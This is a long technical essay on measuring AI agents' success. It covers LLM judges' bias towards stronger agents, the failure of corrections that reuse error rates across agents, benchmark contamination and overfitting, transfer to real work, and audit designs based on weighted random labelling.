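|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −5 points | +4.8 | +6.8 |
| 50% | 0 | +7.5 | +10.7 |
| 60% | +10 | +13.0 | +18.6 |
| 70% | +20 | +18.5 | +26.4 |
| 90% | +40 | +29.5 | +42.1 |

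At 90%, the correction is much more accurate than the raw score, because the agents are far apart and shrinkage is the main problem. At 70%, the raw gain is nearly right because shrinkage and favour almost cancel. At 45%, the new agent is worse, but both the raw and corrected scores show an improvement. Correcting two scores with the same error rates only divides their difference by the gap, so it cannot fix a wrong ranking.

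### Li's study of 20 coding-agent upgrades

Favour does the most harm when two agents perform similarly, as successive versions of an agent usually do. Li collected 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that all used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program for running a model on coding tasks. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before reading any verdicts on the submissions. Twelve of the pairs were plain model upgrades, such as GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol then judged each agent's patches for the same 250 issues.

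Li used the developers' tests, not expert review, to decide whether a patch was correct. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither had labelled any when the paper appeared. "False acceptance" in these results therefore means that a judge accepted a patch that failed the tests.

The judges' false acceptance rates varied widely between agents, from 7.5% to 95% for Gemini, from 9.5% to 90% for GPT-5 mini and from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol. Part of this could be due to agents failing on different issues, so Li compared each agent's failed patches with other agents' failed patches for the same issue. The judges still accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The average rank correlation between an agent's test score and this measure of false acceptance was 0.82. The judges also accepted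 more of the stronger agents' good patches, but this increase was smaller, so the discrimination gap was narrower for stronger agents.

Li found the same pattern in eight submissions that used OpenHands, another program for running coding agents, with an average correlation of 0.94. These agents were new, but they worked on the same 250 issues, and Li designed this check after seeing the first results. Neither group of submissions shows that greater ability itself causes the errors, because the agents also differ in release date, settings and style.

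The judges' false acceptance rate could also appear higher for strong agents if the tests wrongly rejected more of those agents' correct patches. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed failed patches that the judges had accepted, the share of test results it disputed did not rise with the agents' scores. This is some evidence against that explanation, though only human reviewers could settle the question.

For the 20 upgrades, the raw difference in judged rates was off by 3.8 points on average. The judges favoured the new version by an average of 6.8 points, but shrinkage offset about 4 of them. Correcting with the old version's error rates removed that offset and magnified the judges' bias towards the new version.

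| Judge | Average error, raw comparison | Average error, corrected with the old version's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.1 | 16.5 |
| All three | 3.8 | 19.5 |

The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of them it gave a success rate below 0% or above 100%, which Li replaced with 0% or 100% respectively. The judges' median discrimination gaps for these versions were only 19 to 38 points, so the correction multiplied any favour by roughly three to five.

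Some of the added error came from ordinary noise, which the correction also multiplies. When Li simulated judges that don't favour any agent, correcting their scores multiplied the average error by 1.5 to 1.7. For the real judges, the correction multiplied the error by 5.2, so most of the added error came from error rates that differed between versions.

The 19.5-point figure won't necessarily apply elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 judged only some of the patches, and its average error rose from 3.5 points to 5.2 after correction. A judge that could run the code might also have a larger gap. The code and individual verdicts are private, so other researchers can't yet check the calculations.

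The raw verdicts were still useful for a rough ranking of the 35 agents, but they were less reliable for deciding whether an upgrade was real. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically clear improvement where the tests didn't. For example, Li compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a later entry that used the same model with higher reasoning effort and a newer version of the program. The test score changed by −0.4 points, with an interval of −5.2 to +4.4, but the verdicts from GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol showed gains of 8.0 and 9.6 points. In six of the eight cases, the test score also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. The verdicts therefore usually erred by overstating the certainty of an improvement, and they seldom favored a version that was clearly worse.

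### A reversed comparison, and what experts' labels show

On τ-bench's retail tasks, one of the four judges, GPT-6 Sol, clearly reversed the order of two agents. According to the benchmark's check of the final database, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts gave GPT-4o a lead of 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1). The other three judges ranked the agents correctly but overstated the nine-point gap, putting it between 11 and 21 points.

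Li traces the reversal to the rule against calling a tool and replying in the same turn. GPT-6 Sol often cited this rule when rejecting Claude's successful conversations, but never in its 236 rejections of GPT-4o's. A company that wants every rule followed might prefer GPT-6 Sol's verdicts to those of the database check. Correcting one agent's score with the other's error rates made every comparison worse, with average errors of 28 points on the airline tasks and 46 on the retail tasks.

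Only one of Li's three datasets, AgentRewardBench, uses expert labels as the standard, and reusing error rates did much less harm there. Across 15 automatic graders, correcting one agent's score with another agent's error rates raised the average comparison error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The correction made 58% of the comparisons worse, compared with 98% on the coding tasks.

All 15 graders accepted the weakest agent's failures less often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by an average of 6.7 points. They accepted the strongest agent's failures more often, by an average of 5.0 points. This matches the pattern in the coding results, but with only four agents, the match could easily be due to chance. The expert labels are therefore good evidence that graders' error rates differ between agents, but weak evidence that these rates rise with the agent's ability.

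The task-level results differ in direction. On AgentRewardBench, the judges were more likely to accept a failure if other agents had solved the task. On the coding issues they were less likely to, which contradicted Li's prediction. Guessing how a grader will judge a new agent's failures therefore can't replace labelling some of them.

AgentRewardBench also shows that shrinkage can be stronger than you would expect from a grader's overall accuracy. The difference between two agents comes only from tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. On those tasks the graders' gap averaged 55 points, compared with 67 on tasks where both agents had the same result.

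### The case for reusing error rates

Lee and colleagues' defence of reuse is mathematically sound. If a grader's two error rates stay the same, the rates measured on an agent that succeeds 30% of the time also apply to one that succeeds 80% of the time. But the rates can depend on an agent's work even if the grader never sees its name, so the dispute is about whether the two agents' good work is similar enough for the rates to stay the same, and whether their bad work is too.

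In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning, and a judge decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, as a company might reuse error rates measured on an established model to correct a new model's score. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

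| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw lead | Lead after correction with Qwen's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

All four corrected leads had 95% intervals entirely below zero, so the correction made Gemma look clearly worse when it was slightly better. In biology, the judges' discrimination gaps were a clear warning sign, at 38 and 53 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 and 18 on Gemma's. When the error rates were measured separately for each model, the correction no longer made Gemma look clearly worse, but the gaps were so small that the interval for Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points.

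The mathematics results are more worrying because the gaps on the two models' answers were closer together, with differences compatible with zero, so there was no warning. Fiedler therefore treats a clear difference in gaps as a reason not to share error rates, but doesn't consider the lack of one enough reason to share them.

A grader can have the same gap between its acceptance rates for good and bad work on two agents but different error rates on each. If it accepts 90% of the first agent's good work and 20% of its bad work, and 95% of the second agent's good work and 25% of its bad work, the gap is 70 points for both. Reusing the first agent's error rates would still overstate the second agent's success rate by 7.1 points, even with unlimited data. A check of whether error rates carry over should therefore compare the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately.

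The most favourable results for reuse come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). The researchers used one model configuration's responses to Chatbot Arena prompts to learn how to convert a judge's scores into a more expensive measure of quality. They then applied the conversion to four other configurations and checked the average prediction against a small sample from each. It passed for three: a near copy of the original, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for the fourth, which they had designed to be unhelpful, and overstated its quality by 0.31.

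Three passes out of four suggest that reuse can work for ordinary changes to a chatbot. But the expensive measure was GPT-5's judgment, so the tests would not detect a fault that both GPT-5 and the judge miss. The method also tests a different condition from Lee and colleagues'. It assumes that responses with the same judge score are equally good on average, which can fail just because one configuration produces fewer good responses overall. The failed test therefore doesn't prove that the judge's error rates changed.

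The test is worth copying with human labels in place of GPT-5's, but it needs a fair number of them. In the worked example, the correction puts the new agent at 60.7% when the true figure is 50%. A comparison with 100 random expert labels would detect that error little more than half the time at the 5% significance level. Collecting the labels also takes some of the effort that reuse was meant to save, as Fiedler points out.

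*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) examines the related question of whether an adjustment to a judge's stated confidence still works on another kind of task. The main experiment used eight small judges and eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to labelled examples, made the judge's probabilities worse in 34% of transfers from one kind of task to another. Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, made them worse in only 9% when fitted to 16 labels from the new task.

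Comparing 34% with 9% exaggerates the benefit of the new labels, because the method also changed. Platt scaling with 16 new labels did harm in 12% of cases, compared with 13% for temperature scaling with only old labels. The new labels helped Platt scaling, the more flexible method, a lot, but helped temperature scaling only a little. The study used automatic labels and short answers from very small models, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

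Afrin and Shihab also tested whether an adjustment carries over when the model's accuracy is similar on the old and new tasks. The correlation between the difference in accuracy and the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval that included zero. It fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Two agents with the same success rate can also fail in different ways, so a similar success rate is a poor reason to reuse error rates.

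None of these studies contradicts Lee and colleagues' mathematics, but they do undermine the assumption that the error rates stay the same. The safest default is to doubt that assumption until some labelled work from the new agent supports it.

### What grouping attempts can repair

Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long attempts separately, which can work if the grader's errors depend on length. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good short attempts, 50% of good long ones and 10% of bad attempts of either length. The old agent's attempts are 80% short, and the new agent's are 80% long. The old agent truly succeeds on 50% of its attempts at both lengths, and the new one on 60%.

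| Method | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 60% |
| Judged rate | 46% | 38.8% |
| Correction with the old agent's average error rates | 50% | 40% |
| Correction for short and long attempts separately | 50% | 60% |

On average, the grader accepts 82% of the old agent's good work, and applying that figure to the new agent turns a ten-point improvement into a ten-point decline. Correcting by length fixes this. The grader accepts 58% of the new agent's short attempts, which gives (58 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 60%. It accepts 34% of the long ones, which gives (34 − 10)/(50 − 10), again 60%. With $\pi_g$ for the share of the new agent's attempts in group $g$, the general formula is

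$$\hat p = \sum_g \pi_g\,\frac{j_g - a_g}{1 - r_g - a_g}$$

Ameur and colleagues simulated a similar situation with four partly artificial agents and a judge whose errors depended only on the trajectory. They used the exact average error rates in the ordinary correction, which ruled out sampling error in those rates. The corrected estimates were still wrong by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking of the four agents in 250 repetitions. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. Using the exact error rates for each type of trajectory instead reduced the average error from 16.8 to 1.8 points.

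This is strong evidence that averages can be misleading, but the researchers built the favourable condition into the simulation. With real agents, nobody knows the exact rates for each type of trajectory or whether the recorded features are the ones that matter.

Estimating so many rates also takes a lot of labels. Ameur and colleagues sorted attempts into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls, and required at least five good and five bad labelled attempts in each group. With 600 labels, the groups that qualified covered only 21% of the new agent's attempts. With 4,800 labels they covered 80%, but the estimate was still off by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own attempts gave an error of about 2 points. A few broad groups are therefore more practical than many narrow ones, although they leave more variation within each group.

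If a group has no labels, its success rate could be anything from 0% to 100% unless the evaluator makes a further assumption. In the example above, short attempts make up only 20% of the new agent's work, so if experts had labelled no long attempts, the evaluator would know only that the agent's true rate was between 12% and 92%. Assuming that long attempts are like short ones would give a single figure, but that assumption would be a guess. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, the range without such an assumption was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from short trajectories gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

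Grouping also can't remove differences nobody recorded. In Li's study, the judges accepted more of the stronger agents' failures even among failed patches for the same issue, so grouping by issue would not have made the error rates equal. Something else about the patches, perhaps how plausible they looked, affected the verdicts.

Labels from the old agent can't show whether such a difference exists. Afrin and Shihab prove a simple version of this. Two agents could have unlabelled attempts and judge scores that look identical, even though one succeeds 25% of the time and the other 75%. Any method that uses only this information must give both the same estimate, so it will be wrong by at least 25 points for one of them.

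Running the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose it has an 88% chance of accepting a good short attempt and a 36% chance of accepting a good long one, and its runs are independent. A majority vote of three runs would accept 96% of the good short attempts and only 30% of the good long ones, which makes the bias against long attempts worse.

Using several judges helps if their biases point in different directions. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Li counted a conversation as successful only if three of four judges accepted it, and the error in comparing the two agents fell to 0.5 points. On the coding tasks, all three judges favoured the stronger agents, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for single judges.

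## Moving from tested tasks to unseen work

If a benchmark's grader never makes a mistake, an agent's score is its true success rate on the tested tasks. A company that wants to know how the agent will handle the company's own requests still needs that result to carry over to untested work.

### What a perfect grader can't fix

The agent may have seen the tasks in training. If it recalls the answers to 30% of them and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 72%. A perfect grader would correctly accept the recalled answers, but the agent would succeed on only 60% of new tasks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of research on such agents, notes that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found models reproducing details of a solution from the task's identifier alone. Companies rarely publish their full training data, so evaluators usually can't tell which tasks a model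 has seen.

Developers can also fit an agent to a benchmark without retraining the model, by changing the software around it (often called the scaffold or harness) and keeping whatever raises the score. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system that does this automatically. After an agent was tuned on 94 tasks from TerminalWorld, a benchmark of command-line work, its score on the tasks used to screen changes rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 other TerminalWorld tasks, the agent's successes rose from 25 to 28, a difference that chance could easily produce.

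Tuning can also improve an agent's performance on tasks it wasn't tuned on. The same system tuned a browser agent on 300 artificial tasks, and the agent's success rate on 1,260 unseen tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with rule-breaking attempts counted as failures. Much of this gain only brought the agent level with another browser program, in which the same model scored 86.1%. The artificial and unseen tasks also used the same ten web applications, so the result doesn't show how the agent would do on other applications.

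The mix of tasks can change a score even if the agent doesn't change. *Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), tests professional computer work at three levels of difficulty. The tested agents averaged about 48 out of 100 on easy tasks, 26 on medium and 7 on hard. Their average score would therefore be 27 on a benchmark with equal numbers of each level, and 40 on one with 70% easy, 25% medium and 5% hard tasks.

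Benchmarks omit some kinds of work entirely. Sun and colleagues divided computer-based work into 55 fields and found that 16 major benchmarks together left 13 of them uncovered. Their own benchmark has tasks in all 55, but it accepts only tasks with a checkable result, which excludes tasks like "design a role-playing game". Any benchmark with an automatic grader has a similar gap, and the missing work is often the kind whose quality is hardest to judge.

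An agent's working conditions also affect its score. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested the model GLM-4.6 on the same electrical-engineering tasks in two programs. The model averaged 0.78 out of 1 in OpenCode and 0.44 in Aider, although each figure comes from a single run. Time limits can affect scores too. *CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between 30 minutes and two hours to write a program that simulates a physical system. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna submitted nothing for 17 of 80 tasks and scored lower than at the next setting down. For a user who could wait longer, the highest setting might score better.

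### Adjusting for a different mix

A difference in mix is the easiest of these problems to correct:

1. Describe the target work. Draw a random sample of recent jobs that people would give to the agent.
2. Sort the jobs by features that probably affect success, such as how long a person would need, which software the job requires and whether the project has tests. Use only features that are known before the attempt. The number of steps the agent takes is a poor choice, since an agent that gets stuck takes more of them.
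3. Sort the benchmark's tasks in the same way and compare the shares.
4. For each kind of work that appears in both, multiply the agent's success rate on the benchmark by that kind's share of the target work. Add up the results.
5. For the kinds that the benchmark lacks, allow any success rate from 0% to 100%.

In this invented example, the benchmark contains only short and long tasks:

| Kind of work | Agent's success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of target work |
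|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 80% | 32% |
| Long | 40% | 20% | 48% |
| Untested kind | Unknown | 0% | 20% |

The benchmark score is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%, or 72%. On the target work, short and long tasks contribute 0.32 × 80% + 0.48 × 40%, or 44.8%. The untested kind of task adds between 0 and 20 points, so the agent's overall success rate is between 44.8% and 64.8%, which is below the benchmark score even in the best case.

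In general, if $q_g$ is the share of the target work that belongs to kind $g$, $p_g$ the agent's success rate on that kind, and $u$ the untested share, then

$$\sum_g q_g\,p_g \;\le\; \text{success rate on the target work} \;\le\; \sum_g q_g\,p_g + u$$

Testing the agent on a few tasks of the untested kind would narrow this range, but adding more short and long tasks would not. If the agent succeeded on 5 of 10 randomly chosen tasks of the untested kind, the Wilson interval for that kind would be 24% to 76%, and the overall range would shrink to 49.5–60.1%. With 25 successes in 50, the overall range would be 52.1–57.5%.

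These ranges leave out sampling error in the other two rates. If the benchmark has 80 short and 20 long tasks, the 44.8% has a margin of 10.7 points either way, which widens the original range to roughly 34–75%. Nearly all of that margin comes from the 20 long tasks, because they now represent almost half of the work. Adding 80 long tasks would cut the margin to 5.4 points, while adding 80 short ones would cut it only to 10.5.

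A different mix of tasks can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 70% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. It scores 68% on the benchmark, below the first agent's 72%. But in the target work, short and long tasks together contribute 51.2 percentage points to its overall success rate, compared with 44.8 for the first agent. Which agent is better overall still depends on how each performs on the untested kind of task.

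### When tasks of the same kind differ

Reweighting assumes that the benchmark's long tasks are as hard as the company's long tasks. If the company's code is old and has no tests, the agent might succeed on only 20% of its long tasks. The lower end of the range would then be 35.2%, well below the supposed worst case of 44.8%. One precaution is to allow for an error of ten points in either direction in every measured rate, which widens the range from 44.8–64.8% to 36.8–72.8%.

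*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) used features of coding tasks to predict which agents would solve them. The paper evaluated these predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Benchmark | Predictor trained on other tasks from it | Best predictor trained only on other benchmarks | Upper limit for this type of model |
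|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.76 | 0.70 | about 0.91 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.79 | 0.74 | about 0.91 |

The features clearly help, but they leave a lot unexplained, especially on an unfamiliar benchmark. The features also included the reference solution and the tests, which don't exist for work nobody has done yet. Predictions from the problem statement alone were worse on all four benchmarks Ge and colleagues tried. Sorting tasks into a few kinds will therefore correct only part of a mismatch. The surest check is to run the agent on a random sample of the target work and have experts label the results.

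### What each test of transfer holds constant

Evaluators can test whether a score carries over to unseen work in several ways. These tests change different things, so a drop in score could have different causes depending on the test.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks built the same way | Sources, selection rules and grader | Whether the tasks were public |
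| Newly collected tasks | The collection method | Whether the tasks were public, and also their date, projects and perhaps difficulty |
| Fresh cases of known tasks | The problem, the format and the grader | The inputs |
| Another benchmark | The agent | Nearly everything else |

Private tasks built the same way as the public ones are the clearest test for contamination, provided they are equally hard. Jarmak describes two such tests of question answering. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points, though many leading models declined little. Haimes and colleagues (2024) built a matching private version of another public test and found gaps of up to 16 points across 20 models. The gap depends on the model as well as the benchmark, so subtracting an average gap from every model's score would be a mistake.

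The gaps may be larger for coding agents, but the evidence is less controlled. Prathifkumar and colleagues (2025) found that models did roughly three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on control tasks, and six times as well at finding the right files. Both sets came from popular Python projects, but nobody established that the issues were equally difficult, so harder control tasks could explain part of the gap.

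Newly collected tasks count as unseen only for a model whose training ended before they became public. An issue published in August 2025 qualifies for a model trained up to June 2025, but not for one trained up to December 2025. The relevant date is when the issue was published, not when it was added to a benchmark. If evaluators test one model on March's tasks and its successor on September's, the difference between their scores reflects both progress and any change in task difficulty. Running both models on September's tasks avoids this problem.

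Moving to another benchmark is the broadest test and the hardest to interpret. After tuning an agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran it unchanged on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 84.2% of the issues, compared with 80.8% for a different reference agent. They don't report the agent's pre-tuning score on SWE-bench Verified, so the result shows that the tuned agent works well on repository code but not that the tuning helped.

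### Public and held-out scores

CAE-Bench and the Power Systems Agent Benchmark both use fresh cases of known tasks, but they reach opposite results. They also require the agent to do different things.

In CAE-Bench, the agent writes one program per task, for example to calculate the flow of a liquid. It can see the inputs of the public cases but not the correct answers. The benchmark runs the program on the public cases and on held-out cases with different shapes, materials or starting conditions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.21 out of 100 on the public cases and 42.00 on the held-out ones, and all 12 models scored lower on the held-out cases. On the 22 tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol got full marks on the public cases, it averaged 66.97 on the held-out ones.

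That last figure overstates the drop, because picking tasks with a perfect public result favors those where the public case happened to suit the program. The tasks with varying inputs have only 46 public cases. If each belongs to a different task, the published averages imply that GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the other 24 tasks rose from about 8 on the public cases to about 19 on the held-out ones. The overall drop of ten points is the fairer figure, but it doesn't have a single cause because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the public and held-out cases also differ in their inputs and coverage.

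The Power Systems Agent Benchmark has 41 kinds of task, such as calculating the current in a short circuit, and one public case of each. A program makes each held-out case by redrawing the numbers from a private random seed, and checks that the new case is solvable. The agent then works on the new case directly.

| Agent | Public score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.973 | 0.995 |
| Cursor | 0.973 | 1.000 |
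| OpenCode | 0.951 | 0.973 |

None of the three did worse on fresh numbers, so they had not simply memorised the public answers. But the benchmark was new, so models had had little chance to train on it, and each score comes from one run on 41 small problems. The held-out cases also need the same methods as the public ones. An agent that can calculate one short circuit can usually calculate another, whereas CAE-Bench requires a program that works on inputs its author never saw. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how an agent would do on a new kind of task.

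Fresh cases can also expose a faulty grader. On one held-out case, all three agents located a fault in the same section of the network, but the grader's expected answer was a different section. Trashchenkov found that the agents were right and the grader was off by one position. The public example had not revealed the error because the reference solution relied on the same faulty code.

Sun and colleagues made only 150 of their 1,490 tasks public. To check whether these represent the full pool, they ran one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on all 1,490 tasks. The agent's success rates by industry on the public tasks had a correlation of 0.89 with those on the full pool. With 13 industries, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.97. The correlation is also slightly inflated because the full pool includes the public tasks.

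The correlation is good evidence that industries with hard public tasks tend to have hard private ones, but it doesn't show whether the scores are equal. For example, success rates of 10%, 20% and 30% correlate perfectly with rates of 30%, 40% and 50%. The agent did better on the full pool because the private tasks include a larger share of easy ones. Comparing the two sets within each level of difficulty would have shown whether they differed in anything besides the mix of easy and hard tasks.

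### How a private set wears out

Keeping tasks private stops models from training on them, but developers can still use scores on those tasks to choose between versions of an agent. This selection also makes the scores too high.

The best score among several versions is partly luck, as it is for a judge whose developers reuse the labels. If 20 versions all have a true success rate of 60% and their results are independent, the highest score on 100 private tasks will average about 69%, even if nobody at the company reads the tasks.

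Rerunning the winner on the same tasks exposes luck that came from random variation between runs. But if a change happens to suit these particular tasks, the score will be high every time, and only new tasks can show that the improvement is limited to this set.

In the TerminalWorld results, five tuned versions of Salesforce's agent solved 24, 25, 26, 27 and 28 of the 41 held-out tasks, which Zhang and colleagues say never influenced the tuning. If a developer now picked the version that solved 28 because of its score, that one choice would mean the tasks were no longer held out. Chance alone could easily produce a spread of four tasks.

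Jarmak recommends setting the private tasks aside before any tuning begins and opening them only at a decision point fixed in advance. Developers should record each time they open the tasks, and an evaluation service can return only the agreed result instead of a list of failures. Once the results have guided a change, the next final test needs new tasks, as with a judge's check set.

A generator like Trashchenkov's makes it easy to create new tasks, since a new seed produces a new set of cases. Each seed can be used for only one round, because the cases or answers are no longer secret once published. Sun and colleagues instead plan to move private tasks into the public set over time and replace those they retire. With either approach, scores from different rounds come from different tasks, so the old agent must be rerun on the new tasks for a fair comparison.

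### Outcomes that appear only later

A team may merge an agent's change and revert it three weeks later because it slows down another service. Nobody could have seen the fault when the experts accepted the change, but for a company that cares about the state of its code in three months, the change was a failure.

The maintainers in METR's study said only whether they would merge a patch, so their answers can't show how many merged patches would have lasted. *Agents' Last Exam* and *DarwinX* also grade the work when the agent finishes. CAE-Bench comes closer to measuring this because it puts the finished program to further use. Some programs earned full marks on the public cases but scored zero on a held-out case. Most of these ran normally and returned a result in the right format, but with inaccurate numbers. A user might not notice such an error for a long time.

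Measuring later outcomes requires a definition of failure and a fixed period, such as 90 days after the merge. Suppose a team has merged 100 of an agent's changes. Sixty are at least 90 days old, and the team reverted six of those within the period. It has also reverted one of the 40 newer changes. Dividing seven by 100 gives 7%, which is too low because most of the newer changes still have time to fail. The 60 older changes give 10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 20%. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients still under observation, can also include the newer changes by counting each for as long as it has been in use.

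If experts accept 54.2% of an agent's attempts and the team reverts 10% of those within 90 days, then 48.8% of the attempts are accepted and still in place after 90 days. This calculation can't show whether the experts rejected work that would have lasted, because nobody merged the rejected attempts.

A revert is also an imperfect sign of bad work. Teams revert good changes when plans shift, and they leave faulty ones in place when nobody notices the fault or someone fixes it in a later commit. Counting later fixes as well as reverts helps, as does tracking similar human changes in the same project over the same period. If the team reverts 9% of the human changes, a 10% rate for the agent is unremarkable.

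## Auditing new work as it arrives

A grader's error rates measured on an old agent may be wrong for a new one, and benchmark tasks may differ from the work people give the new agent. Having blinded experts label a random sample of the new work avoids both problems, because the error rates are then measured with the same agent, grader and tasks that the conclusion is about.

The conclusion covers only the batch the sample came from. Applying it to next month's work assumes that the agent and the requests stay much the same, so the audit has to continue as long as people rely on the score.

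### Giving every attempt a known chance

Software can draw the sample as attempts finish. For each attempt, it runs the grader, looks up the probability of labelling that kind of attempt, draws a random number to decide whether to select it, and stores the probability with the record. Every attempt needs a probability above zero, and nobody should replace a sampled attempt because it is long or tedious.

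Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts in a month and the grader accepts 7,000. The team labels 2% of the accepted attempts and 10% of the rejected ones:

| Grader's verdict | Attempts | Labelled | Good | Each label stands for | Estimated good attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 7,000 | 140 | 112 | 50 | 5,600 |
| Rejects | 3,000 | 300 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

The weighted estimate of the share of good work is 59% (5,900 in 10,000), plus or minus 4.7 points. The unweighted share is lower, at 32% (142 in 440), because most of the labels went to rejected attempts. The false acceptance rate estimated from the same labels is 34% (95% interval 27% to 42%), and the false rejection rate is 5.1% (3.6% to 7.1%). None of these estimates uses an error rate from an earlier agent.

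If rejected attempts had no chance of being labelled, the team would know only that the true rate was between about 56% and 86%, even before allowing for sampling error.

The original split of the 440 labels makes sense if the team mainly wants to know how much good work the grader rejects, but other samples of the same size would have a smaller margin. A plain random sample, drawn without looking at the verdicts, would have a margin of 4.6 points, slightly less than this one. Labelling about 333 accepted and 107 rejected attempts would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points, as would dividing the labels in proportion to the size of each group. But with fewer rejected attempts labelled, the interval for the false rejection rate would widen to 2.9–8.7%.

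Finding the best division requires rough estimates of the shares of good work, which a pilot can provide. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which covers AI-generated labels used in statistical studies, recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 records before the main audit. Readers see the records in shuffled order, without the AI's label or the sampling group. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the usual formula would give that group no further labels, so the method sets a minimum for the assumed error share, based on the rule of three. After 30 labels without an error, for example, the team would plan as if the error share were 10%.

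The team can set the labelling chance to 100% for attempts that users complained about. Each of these then counts once in the estimate, while an ordinary accepted attempt still counts 50 times. This lets the team investigate every complaint without making the agent look worse than it is, if the team identifies the complaints before drawing the rest of the sample.

### Predicting every label and correcting the predictions

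The grader's verdict is only one clue to whether an attempt is good. Its length, the type of task and the number of tool calls may help too. Augmented inverse-probability weighting uses all of them:

1. For every attempt, predict the chance that an expert would accept it.
2. Average the predictions over all attempts, labelled or not.
3. For each labelled attempt, subtract the prediction from the expert's label, which is 1 for good work and 0 for bad.
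4. Divide each of these differences by the attempt's chance of being labelled, add them up and divide by the total number of attempts.
5. Add the result to the average prediction.

If $f_i$ is the prediction for attempt $i$, $c_i$ its chance of being labelled, $y_i$ the expert's label, and $L_i$ is 1 for labelled attempts and 0 for the rest, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_i + \frac{L_i}{c_i}\,(y_i - f_i)\right]$$

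The predictions can be wrong without biasing the result. In the example, suppose someone predicts that experts would accept 90% of the accepted attempts and 20% of the rejected ones. The average prediction is 69%, which is ten points too high. The differences add up to −14 among the 140 labelled accepted attempts, or −700 after multiplying by 50. They add up to −30 among the 300 rejected ones, or −300 after multiplying by 10. The correction is −1,000 in 10,000, or −10 points, which brings the estimate back to 59%.

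Good predictions make the estimate more precise only if they distinguish between attempts with the same grader verdict. Suppose experts would accept 92% of the 5,000 short attempts that the grader accepted, but only 50% of the 2,000 long ones. Predictions that reflected this difference would cut the margin from 4.7 to about 4.2 points with the original 440 labels.

The prediction for an attempt must not use that attempt's label. Otherwise, a flexible model could fit the labelled attempts so closely that the differences between its predictions and the labels would be near zero, and those differences would not correct its mistakes on the other attempts. The usual solution is to divide the attempts into several parts and predict each part with a model fitted to the others.

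Ameur and colleagues tried the method on the four partly artificial agents whose full ranking the ordinary correction had never recovered. With a uniform random audit, the estimates were off by 2.3 points on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 93.9% of the time. When they instead audited attempts with hard-to-predict labels more often, the average error was 2.1 points and the intervals contained the true rate 95.0% of the time.

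More sophisticated ways of choosing which attempts to audit therefore helped little. In a separate simulation with 20,000 attempts, the variance was 7.7% above the theoretical minimum for a uniform audit and 7.6% above it for a two-stage audit, which used early results to decide which attempts to check next. The two-stage audit had a clear advantage only with far more attempts, coming within 1.8% of the minimum at 500,000. Most teams can start with simple audit probabilities fixed in advance.

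Ameur and colleagues also compared a random audit with a panel of three judges that used no human labels. The panel's average error rose to 3.4 points as the judges' mistakes became more alike, while the average error from auditing 10% of the attempts stayed below one point. All these results come from simulations that treat expert labels as correct, so they confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold. The team did not test it on real agents with live judges.

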